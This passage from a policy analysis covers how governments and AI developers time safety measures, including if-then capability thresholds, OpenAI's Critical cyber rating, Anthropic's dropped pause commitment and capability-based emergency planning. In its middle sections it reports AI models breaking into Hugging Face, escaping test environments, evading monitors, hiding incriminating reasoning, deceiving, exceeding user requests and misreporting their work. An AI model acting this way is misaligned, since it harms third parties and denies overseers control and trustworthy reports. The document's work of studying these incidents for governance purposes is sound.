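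The UK scores also have gaps. All three scenarios with a capability score of 3 or more have an adoption score of at least 4, so none shows highly capable AI that the public or employers reject. The office concedes that such rejection could happen and that public trust might be one of the most important factors. Only one scenario, Take-Off, has very fast progress, and its leading AI is deceptive, so planners cannot tell whether a policy fails there because of the speed or the deception. A second version with equally fast progress but trustworthy AI would separate the two. The office encourages departments to write their own versions.

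The UK set deliberately leaves out any new action by the UK government, so that a policy team can see what happens without its proposal before adding it. The first edition calls it "implausible" that the government would do nothing before 2030, but also warns against overstating what one country can achieve. This approach suits stress testing but is a poor basis for estimating how much good a policy would do, because the comparison is with a government that takes no new action while other countries act. Leaving out new policies also hides conflicts between them, such as a plan to speed up AI adoption in hospitals and a rule that slows it down.

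Finally, scenarios do not determine which policies a government should choose. The first edition names three "low regret" areas: reducing bias, improving people's AI skills and strengthening international cooperation. These give little guidance on how to divide a budget, partly because few ministers would object to any of them. The office presents its scenarios as a tool for developing policy and leaves the decisions to departments. It reports that departments use the scenarios widely, which is evidence of demand but does not show that decisions have improved.

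Planners have to add costs, priorities and named people who will act to the scenarios. Some planners use scenarios to list what a government must be able to do in a crisis, while others follow a single storyline in more detail to see where someone could have intervened. They also need to know which scenario is unfolding. The office tells users to ask what they would measure to find out, but does not say which measurements to use or what result should prompt a government to act.

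## Thresholds and indicators that decide when to act

AI developers have gone further than scenario planners in specifying which results should make them act. The largest have relied on if-then commitments, in which a company promises to take a stated measure if a stated capability appears. The company doesn't have to predict when AI will be able to help someone build a biological weapon, but it must notice when that happens and have its safeguards ready by then.

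### The parts of an if-then commitment

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, while a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. In 2026, a model reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

| Part | How it worked for the Critical cyber level |
|---|---|
| Capability | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal |
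| Test | Public and private benchmarks, plus expert assessments |
| Margin | OpenAI began to act when it could not rule out that the model had reached the level |
| Measure owed | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, during development and before release |
| Who decides | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends, the company's leaders approve or reject, and a board committee oversees them |

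Companies need a safety margin because tests are imprecise and safeguards take time to build. Google DeepMind uses an internal alert to provide one. Its alert for machine learning research seems to be set well above the point at which AI starts to speed up that research, because the lab's chief credited AI with recent gains only a month after its models had tested well below the alert level.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy matched each level of capability with a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 safeguards mainly protect against people with modest resources who want to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic activated them in May 2025, and they include classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet specify safeguards for models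 several generations away. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks, which laws in California, New York and the European Union now require of frontier developers.

### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

OpenAI first treated a model as having High cybersecurity capability in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model, Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

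By then OpenAI had another reason for caution, because a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, and a longer hold on the largest planned run, which restarted on 28 August. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

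OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led test, Astra took control of a computer through a well-protected browser that had opened a malicious file. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that the model was Critical (*Path to Astra*, 2026) and released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

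Because of the commitment, OpenAI delayed training, paid for more monitoring and at first gave only a small group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work. But just 27 days passed between the first warning and the release. Whether that was long enough depends on the safeguards. In a test that used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting past Astra's refusals within eight attempts. The attacker would still face classifiers and account monitoring, so half of such attacks would not necessarily succeed.

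Reading the model's written reasoning also became a weaker safeguard. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over that reasoning than Sol did and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. It sometimes succeeded in evading the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI notes that these tests were artificial and that Astra broke security restrictions less often overall. Even so, a company that relies on this safeguard should worry when it weakens in its most dangerous model.

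The Hugging Face break-in showed that the framework set too high a threshold for requiring safeguards during development. It required them only at the Critical level, and OpenAI had not rated any model Critical when the break-in happened. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but those did not protect Hugging Face from a model still being tested.

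OpenAI has since moved towards a rule that applies whether or not a model has reached a threshold. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the framework dates from 2023, and that models are now approaching or reaching thresholds that were hypothetical then.

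### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It also did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised tasks and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

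The problem here was how the model behaved, but the published cyber thresholds cover what a model is able to do. Behaviour does not follow a steady trend. In one test without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach off-limits systems 56% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, yet the version after Astra was worse on related measures. A government therefore can't extrapolate behaviour as it can a time horizon, and would have to test every model.

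Shelving a finished model is better evidence of restraint than a written promise. But OpenAI probably gave up less than it might have, because GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale only weeks before and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Withholding its only answer to a rival's model would be a harder test of the company's restraint.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced that commitment in February 2026. The company now lists the measures it will take regardless of what its competitors do and, separately, the stricter measures it thinks the whole industry should take. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals, which it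 promises to grade itself on, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

Anthropic says it could not tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

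Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to provide the safeguards that the highest levels would need. Anthropic cites a RAND report that says protecting a model's weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from national security agencies.

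Competition also played a part. An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some now consider every AI company's safety promises worthless and ask why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

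Ambiguous tests are a good reason to introduce safeguards early, as Anthropic says it did, but not to give up the option of stopping. The competition argument is stronger, because pausing alone might only give a less careful developer the lead. However, Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing puts the company at a disadvantage. A promise to pause if named rivals did the same would have committed Anthropic to less but been more credible. Anthropic can still choose to slow down, as it did when it delayed a training run in November, but outsiders can no longer rely on it to do so.

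### RAND's approach to timing

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues proposes that governments could use different evidence for each area of policy instead of a single set of thresholds.

Security policy should respond to what AI models have been shown to do. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it, so governments need trusted access to models before release. They also need to assess whether a new ability would help attackers in practice, since attackers may face obstacles that a test leaves out. For security policy, Sarma and colleagues advise assuming that AI will advance at the faster end of the plausible range.

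Governments can wait to change economic policy until they observe effects such as job losses, falling wages or rising productivity. They need to arrange funding and administration in advance, however, because expanding unemployment insurance or retraining programmes takes years of legislative work. If AI replaced a large share of office workers within a year or two, retraining might still fail for lack of comparable new jobs.

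Support for research, computing infrastructure and training should stay constant even when forecasts change. Research programmes take years to produce results, and a government that repeatedly starts and stops them loses staff and momentum.

To keep track of where AI is heading, the review proposes five indicator domains:

| Domain | What to watch | What it would help settle |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning problems unlike the training data | Whether current methods can produce genuine reasoning |
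| R&D automation | The share of AI research tasks that AI does, and its part in finding new research directions | Whether AI could speed up its own development |
| Economic utility | Productivity, and adoption beyond pilot projects | How long new abilities take to change the economy |
| Compute investment | The cost of training runs, and whether more compute still brings more ability | Whether current methods face diminishing returns |
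| Sensitive capabilities | Results in cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous operations, as judged by the appropriate agencies | Whether a model's knowledge has become an ability to act |

The domains are sensible, but the review's account of current performance was out of date within months. In April it described models as well below expert level on FrontierMath and limited in carrying out complex operations alone. By September GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed FrontierMath's hardest tier and received its Critical cyber rating. Sarma and colleagues expected something like this, and warn that annual assessments would be too slow if AI advances quickly. They recommend following several imperfect indicators in real time.

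### The case against automatic tripwires

Sarma and colleagues advise against letting these indicators trigger a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten benchmarks that were expected to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any of these events. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when they are reached, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

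That history supports the opposite conclusion about equally well, since governments may have done nothing after each milestone because none had promised to act. An automatic response is dangerous when the measure is drastic, such as shutting down a data centre after one unreliable test, but much easier to defend when the measure is modest and reversible, such as sending testers or requiring a company to report.

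The review recommends that a government expecting slow progress revisit its assumptions if AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. AI could meet the first trigger soon. At the recent rate of growth, METR's time horizon would rise from 27 hours to 80, or two weeks of full-time work, in about six months, though AI would succeed at tasks of that length only half the time. Each trigger needs a named official and a deadline, or the reassessment may never lead to a decision.

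### The costs of acting early and late

The usual argument for preparing early is that governments acting too late may face dangerous models without safeguards, rush regulation and fall behind better-prepared countries. These failures are visible, and people can trace them to a decision. Even if advanced AI does not arrive until 2050, the argument goes, early preparation would still have produced skilled staff and testing facilities.

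Acting too early also causes harm, though it is harder to see. Large companies can comply with rules more easily than start-ups can, and restrictions on open models can concentrate power in a few laboratories. Badly designed rules may stop defenders from using AI or discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions never attempted. Sarma and colleagues add that the argument for early preparation can justify almost any precaution, because its supporters can always point to a possible catastrophe.

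One proposal is to spend first on measures that are useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly: technical expertise, the ability to test models, and forums for international coordination. Other policies depend on an assumption about timing, which governments should state openly. Governments that impose strict safety requirements in the near term are assuming fast progress, and those that wait and see on jobs are assuming slow progress. This division helps, but it doesn't settle the hardest decisions. Mandatory limits on a model's release are expensive if they come too early and slow to introduce, so ministers have to guess how fast AI will improve.

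### How far AI advances during a response

The size of the safety margin depends on how long the response takes. If a response takes *L* months and the measured ability doubles every *D* months, the ability grows in the meantime by a factor of:

growth = 2^(L/D)

| Time to respond | Growth if ability doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if ability doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
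| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | about 100 times | 11 times |

To have a measure ready when models reach a threshold, a government has to start work when their ability equals the threshold divided by the factor by which ability grows during preparation. Suppose it wants a new inspection system in place before models reach a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of work, and the system takes a year to build. Public models are already at 27 hours. At the older growth rate, the government should start when models reach 49 hours, which is about six months away. At the recent rate, it should have started at 16 hours and is nearly three months late.

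The margin should be larger to allow for measurement error. The true horizon could be 2.3 times the estimate, so a cautious government would have started when the estimate reached about seven hours, a level that public models passed between November 2025 and February 2026. If the estimate was correct, the government would have started hiring inspectors roughly four months sooner than necessary, which is a minor drawback.

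The response time also has to include gathering evidence and reaching a decision. During a six-month laboratory study, models' time horizons would roughly triple, which is essentially the problem Anthropic had in biology. Planners usually have more control over the response time than over the doubling time. A government that has already passed the law and hired the staff might act within a month instead of two years, and in that time models' time horizons would grow by about a fifth instead of a hundredfold.

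The formula measures growth on a test, and a tenfold longer time horizon does not make a model ten times as dangerous. It also assumes smooth growth, but some abilities may appear suddenly. OpenAI's ratings give a rougher guide that doesn't depend on the formula. A government that began a one-year programme when OpenAI first rated a model High would have been about halfway through when OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical.

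### Disputed thresholds and outside checks

An if-then commitment also fails if people cannot agree that its condition has been met. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, observe that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that there is no reliable way to confirm when a model has crossed one. They compare this with climate negotiations, where disagreement over thresholds can block joint action. They also argue that without enforcement, competitive pressure tends to defeat voluntary restraint.

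In Astra's case, OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests, judged its own safeguards and released the model. It did plan to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. In December, three months after the release, the UK AI Security Institute reported that its own results supported the Critical rating.

Checking the safeguards is harder than checking the capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The criticism still applies to the phrase "sufficiently minimize", which gives outsiders no figure to check.

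Anthropic's new policy provides for outside experts to review its risk reports with little or no redaction and publish their assessments. This could help a great deal, but Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and the models it had in February did not yet require a review. Anthropic can also change the rules while outsiders are still studying them, and it revised the policy three more times between April and the end of May. Some revision is reasonable when the technology moves this fast, but unless someone independent compares the versions, outsiders cannot tell whether a change improves the policy or weakens it for the company's convenience.

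Mengesha and colleagues want governments to check and enforce these commitments. They also want governments to decide, well before a model crosses a threshold, who will act and with what authority. To confirm Astra's rating in August, a government would have needed a secure place to run the model, experts who could judge an attack on a well-protected browser, and either OpenAI's cooperation or the legal power to demand access.

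## Building government capacity before writing detailed rules

Few governments had the capacity to check Astra's rating themselves. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, propose that governments build this capacity now and delay most restrictions until they know more.

### The argument for capacity first

Winter and Bullock make four assumptions:

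- Transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, has a real chance of arriving within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it.
- A technology with such important military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
- The institutions that provide this oversight take years to build.

If all four are true, governments can do harm by building institutions too late or by imposing restrictions too early. An unused testing laboratory wastes public money, but a badly designed rule can stay in force for decades. Winter and Bullock give the example of the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress passed it to deal with home taping, but the personal computer soon made it mostly obsolete. They think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet has held up better.

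The strategy is "radical" because it calls for governments to commit almost unlimited money, effort and political capital. On this view, even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would be worth taking. That reasoning justifies nearly every measure, so it doesn't help a minister decide which to fund first. Skilled people are also scarcer than money, and having engineers read company reports leaves them less time to test models.

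Winter and Bullock reject "anticipatory governance", by which they mean predicting a technology's course and regulating it in advance. Their own proposal is a form of anticipatory governance in the broader sense that Guston and the OECD use.

Their fourth assumption also creates a problem for them. If capacity takes years to build and a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects, much of the work will finish too late. A government could still arrange some of it within months, such as contract terms and borrowed experts.

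### What each measure would let a government decide

**Reporting and transparency.** AI companies would publish safety information that reveals no trade secrets and report more sensitive details, such as test results and security arrangements, to a government office. After a few years of these reports, officials could judge whether a new result was unusual enough to justify a rule. The Biden administration proposed a similar reporting requirement, but the proposal lapsed after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Preparing the reports would have taken longer than sending them, although developers already do most of the testing.

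**Information-gathering powers.** Companies may not report honestly, so the next step is to give government or independent auditors the right to check their reports. Auditors would assess whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. Based on what they find, a government could decide whether to keep relying on voluntary commitments.

**Whistleblower protection.** Employees may see a danger even when their company is breaking no law. Winter and Bullock point out that a developer could probably have legally released a model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview without warning anyone. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect staff who tell a US agency about "substantial and specific" dangers. An early tip could let officials investigate while the release can still be delayed.

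An agency can change which AI models a rule covers much faster than a legislature can, though voters have less control over an agency. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, and the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the bill's cutoff would have required a new law.

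Winter and Bullock want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, a permanent legal basis and more money. They also want governments to subsidise independent testers. Without its own test results, a government has to trust the developer about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

**Security for model weights.** Delaying a dangerous model at a government's request achieves little if a foreign intelligence service has already stolen the weights. Winter and Bullock propose detailed voluntary security standards, which the government could make a condition of its grants and contracts. The US military already does this with cybersecurity rules for its suppliers.

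**Information sharing.** Agencies need to set up secure channels with each other before an emergency, because a health department and an intelligence service cannot easily do so in a few days. Allies could share test results, as the British and American institutes have done. Guidance on competition law would let companies exchange safety information without fear of prosecution. These channels would help governments decide whether to act together.

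**Technical hiring.** Private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. Winter and Bullock suggest that the US government keep a reserve of private-sector experts to call on in an emergency, and that EU bodies face less pressure to balance nationalities when they recruit. They consider hiring the most important measure, which is reasonable because governments need people who can read the reports and run the tests.

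### The Center for a New American Security's plan

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had reached similar conclusions five months earlier. Its *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommends building capacity for situational awareness, policymaking that can adapt quickly, and incident response. It also calls for a well-funded CAISI and stronger whistleblower protection.

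The plans differ most on whether to compel companies to cooperate. Winter and Bullock favour mandatory reporting now. CNAS would continue with voluntary sharing while officials prepare a plan for mandatory sharing and testing, in case companies stop cooperating as openness becomes more expensive for them. Having that plan ready could save months, but only if officials also agree on what would count as a failure of voluntary sharing, such as a developer refusing access to a new model.

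CNAS assigns more of the work to named offices and focuses more on what happens after something goes wrong, including joint exercises and formal reviews of incidents. Both plans use nuclear power as a warning, but Winter and Bullock suggest that overregulation arguably deprived the public of cheap, clean energy, while CNAS emphasises the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which set the industry back for decades. These explanations are compatible, because a frightened public often demands strict rules. Together they support both preparing for accidents and avoiding premature restrictions.

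### The powers governments have now

| Power | California and New York | European Union | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain safety information | Published safety plans and incident reports | Safety plans, model reports and incident reports | Voluntary, with an incident-reporting system planned |
| Test a model | No | Yes | Only if the developer agrees |
| Restrict a model | No | Yes | No licensing power under the June 2026 order |
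| Fine a developer | Up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No fines under the voluntary arrangements |

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly require large developers to publish safety plans like those they already wrote voluntarily. Developers must also report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. SB 53's whistleblower protections apply only to staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risks. An engineer on another team who notices a danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking.

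The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). The maximum fine would be $600 million, or 3% of revenue, for a company with revenue of $20 billion, which was about OpenAI's annual rate at the end of 2025.

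The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, also requires forecasts. Companies that sign its safety chapter must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. These estimates could help a regulator decide when to start a year-long recruitment programme. However, developers' forecasts have a mixed record, and a company could meet the requirement with a range of dates too wide to give much warning.

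The Commission may soon test its powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month (Reuters, December 2026). Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). If they are right, the Commission's powers do not cover the testing during which OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face.

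*Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026), a podcast discussion, considers the risk that Europe will regulate without the expertise to enforce its rules. Europe also finds it harder to gather information about frontier developers because most of them are in the United States.

### The US approach and the Super Intelligence Force

The US government has built some capacity without requiring much of developers. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models", so the NSA can easily update the definition. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order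 states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

A second document from the same month, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), tells agencies to use special hiring and pay powers and to start creating a reserve of outside AI experts. It also offers willing companies help with security, including threat intelligence and staff vetting. This is close to what Winter and Bullock recommended in April, although much of it depends on funding from Congress.

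The June order has the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the assessment of models. CAISI's parent agency has only a consulting role, whereas CNAS wanted CAISI to lead. Security agencies have classified facilities and knowledge of foreign attackers, but their judgments will be harder for the public to check.

In September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

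Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibilities, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Trump did not explain at the launch what powers the task force would have (*Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, The News International, 2026).

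The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force is planning a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Its leaders said they would not tolerate delayed notification, but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their meeting. Without a legal duty to report, they would have to rely mainly on government contracts and political pressure. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards.

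The 120 days, counted from the adoption of the charter, end on 12 February 2027. At the recent rate, AI time horizons will roughly double in that period. The federal government would then have a report and perhaps an incident-reporting system, but it would still need legislation to inspect an unwilling developer's model or stop its release.

### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly say that this approach suits the AI industry, because companies face few restrictions while the government prepares. Winter and Bullock reply that the light burden is intentional, and that they do not want companies to govern themselves, because companies have to put shareholders first and cannot force a reckless competitor to follow shared standards. Bullock (2026) adds that companies would benefit from a competent regulator if the public suddenly demanded rules. This reply to the critics works only if the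 rules eventually come, and Winter and Bullock name no date or capability that would end the light-touch period. A law that created reporting duties could also require legislators to reconsider stricter rules when a model reached a stated threshold.

A government may also lack political will when it needs it. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023 and that a bill for federal AI evaluations had no serious chance of passing. They argue that their measures are still far more likely to pass than a ban on frontier development. They also want Congress to leave state laws in place until it has a federal replacement. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

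In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney, who runs public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues that experts should draft good legislation before a shock, because major laws often follow one. The United States, for example, created NASA within a year of the Soviet launch of Sputnik. He estimates that a capable CAISI would cost about $84 million a year and blames inertia and low political priority for the lack of funding. If Congress will not fund something this cheap and uncontroversial, supporters of radical optionality cannot assume that it will pass harder measures in time.

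A government could also misuse its new capacity. Winter and Bullock think elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and they suggest that officials should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They argue that reporting duties and skilled staff are difficult to abuse, but they deliberately leave out broader emergency powers. To illustrate the danger, they cite a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation, using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime. Leaving out emergency powers reduces this danger, but a well-informed government might still be unable to act quickly.

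Supporters of immediate strict rules argue that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies them. Winter and Bullock respond that research would continue in authoritarian countries, and that advanced AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They ask those supporters to back capacity-building anyway, as a first step.

Winter and Bullock's case for waiting is strongest when the harm is speculative and much weaker for the Hugging Face break-in, which has already happened and has a fairly clear cause. A government can require developers to isolate and monitor models during hacking tests without predicting transformative AI. The rule could let each company choose the technical method, an approach Winter and Bullock suggest for keeping regulation flexible.

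## Emergency plans and the exercises that test them

Even a government with skilled testers and inspectors will fail to prevent some emergencies, so it also needs plans for dealing with them. The UK had detailed pandemic plans before COVID-19, but it had designed them for influenza.

### How the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic

The UK government keeps a national risk register, which ranks threats by likelihood and potential harm. An influenza pandemic topped the register from 2008 to 2020. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the response to COVID-19 was ineffective because plans based on an influenza pandemic did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the disease. The 2017 register also included new infectious diseases, but with an estimate of up to 100 deaths. By the end of 2023, more than 235,000 deaths had involved COVID-19, according to Civil Service World's *Covid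 Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

The National (2024) reported that the official inquiry found a coronavirus pandemic "was foreseeable". *Pandemic Preparedness in UK National Security Documents*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, found that the UK was the only country in its sample whose pre-2020 security documents mentioned SARS, a similar disease. Naming a threat achieves little if the government then spends its money and attention on a higher-ranked one.

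The UK could make a similar mistake with AI. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the assessment behind the register leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a yearly chance below 1 in 100,000. The government also classes AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term pressure rather than a sudden emergency. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* highlights six risks, and AI is not among them. The guide begins with "disease X", a placeholder for an unidentified pathogen, so British planners now accept that they must prepare for a pandemic without knowing its cause.

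### Planning around what a government can do

Capability-based planning extends that idea to other emergencies. Planners describe many possible crises, list the actions a government might need to take, and look for actions that would help in many of those crises. Each of these is a response capability, written as an action and its target, such as "contain × data centres" or "restore × hospital networks".

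Defence and homeland security planners already work this way, but a poor choice of scenarios can distort the results. The US government once based a national list of response capabilities on 15 scenarios, of which 12 involved terrorism, so the list favoured responses to terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid this by choosing scenarios systematically. They use four types of AI crisis:

- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably stop or correct an AI system
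- a dangerous concentration of power
- biological threats made worse by AI
- cyberattacks made worse by AI.

For each of the four types of crisis, the researchers chose three questions, each with two possible answers. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether anyone intended the harm, whether a few people or many have the technology, and whether the AI acts alone or needs human approval. This gives eight combinations of answers for each type, or 32 in all. The researchers looked for a published scenario to fit each combination, and chose the more severe one if several fitted. The number of scenarios is given as 28 in one place in their paper and 29 in another, so they apparently did not fill every combination.

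They then rate each response capability in each scenario on five criteria:

| Criterion | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for it? | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | Yes or no |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much would it improve the outcome? | 1 to 3 |
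| Side effects | How much harm would it do? | 1 to 3 |

The raters assess each action at the earliest point when a well-meaning government would know it was needed, agree to it and be able to carry it out. Shutting down a data centre on the first day of a crisis, for example, might work very well, but officials may not yet know that they need to. The raters write down their reasons before giving a score.

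### The "no-regret" rule

The ratings do not determine what a government should build, because that depends on its goals. A cautious government might want only actions with minimal side effects, while another might prepare mainly for the worst disasters. Mengesha and colleagues offer several decision rules for different goals. Their "no-regret" rule gives each response capability a score:

no-regret score = number of scenarios in which it applies, effectiveness is at least 2 and side effects are at most 2

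The table below applies the rule to three response capabilities in four scenarios, using invented ratings. The first number in each cell is effectiveness and the second is side effects. A dash means the response does not apply.

| Response capability | Attack on hospital networks | Engineered virus | Uncontrolled AI agents | AI-assisted coup | No-regret score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate × government departments | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 3 |
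| Restore × hospital networks | 3, 1 | – | 2, 1 | – | 2 |
| Shut down × data centres | 2, 3 | – | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 1 |

Coordination gets the highest score because it helps in every scenario except the coup. Shutting down data centres would help in three scenarios but would do too much harm in two of them. Under a stricter rule that requires an effectiveness of 3, coordination scores zero because it never decides the outcome by itself, while the other two score one each.

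Mengesha and colleagues describe a no-regret action as one that never backfires, but the rule still gives a point to shutting down data centres, which does severe harm in two scenarios. The rule also doesn't account for budgets. Any purely financial cost gets the lowest rating for side effects, so an emergency contact list could score the same as a national network of backup power stations. A finance ministry would have to add the price of each response capability before using the ranking.

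### Results from a small pilot

Mengesha and colleagues identified 65 response capabilities but rated only 13 of them, each once or twice. They did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of outside experts. They treat the results as illustrations of the method, and the ratings are not a sound basis for setting budgets.

In the pilot, mobilising government institutions to work together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every rule except the one that counts only decisive actions. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%, the highest share. This matches the invented example and is a reason to plan for more than coordination, even though coordination is popular and cheap.

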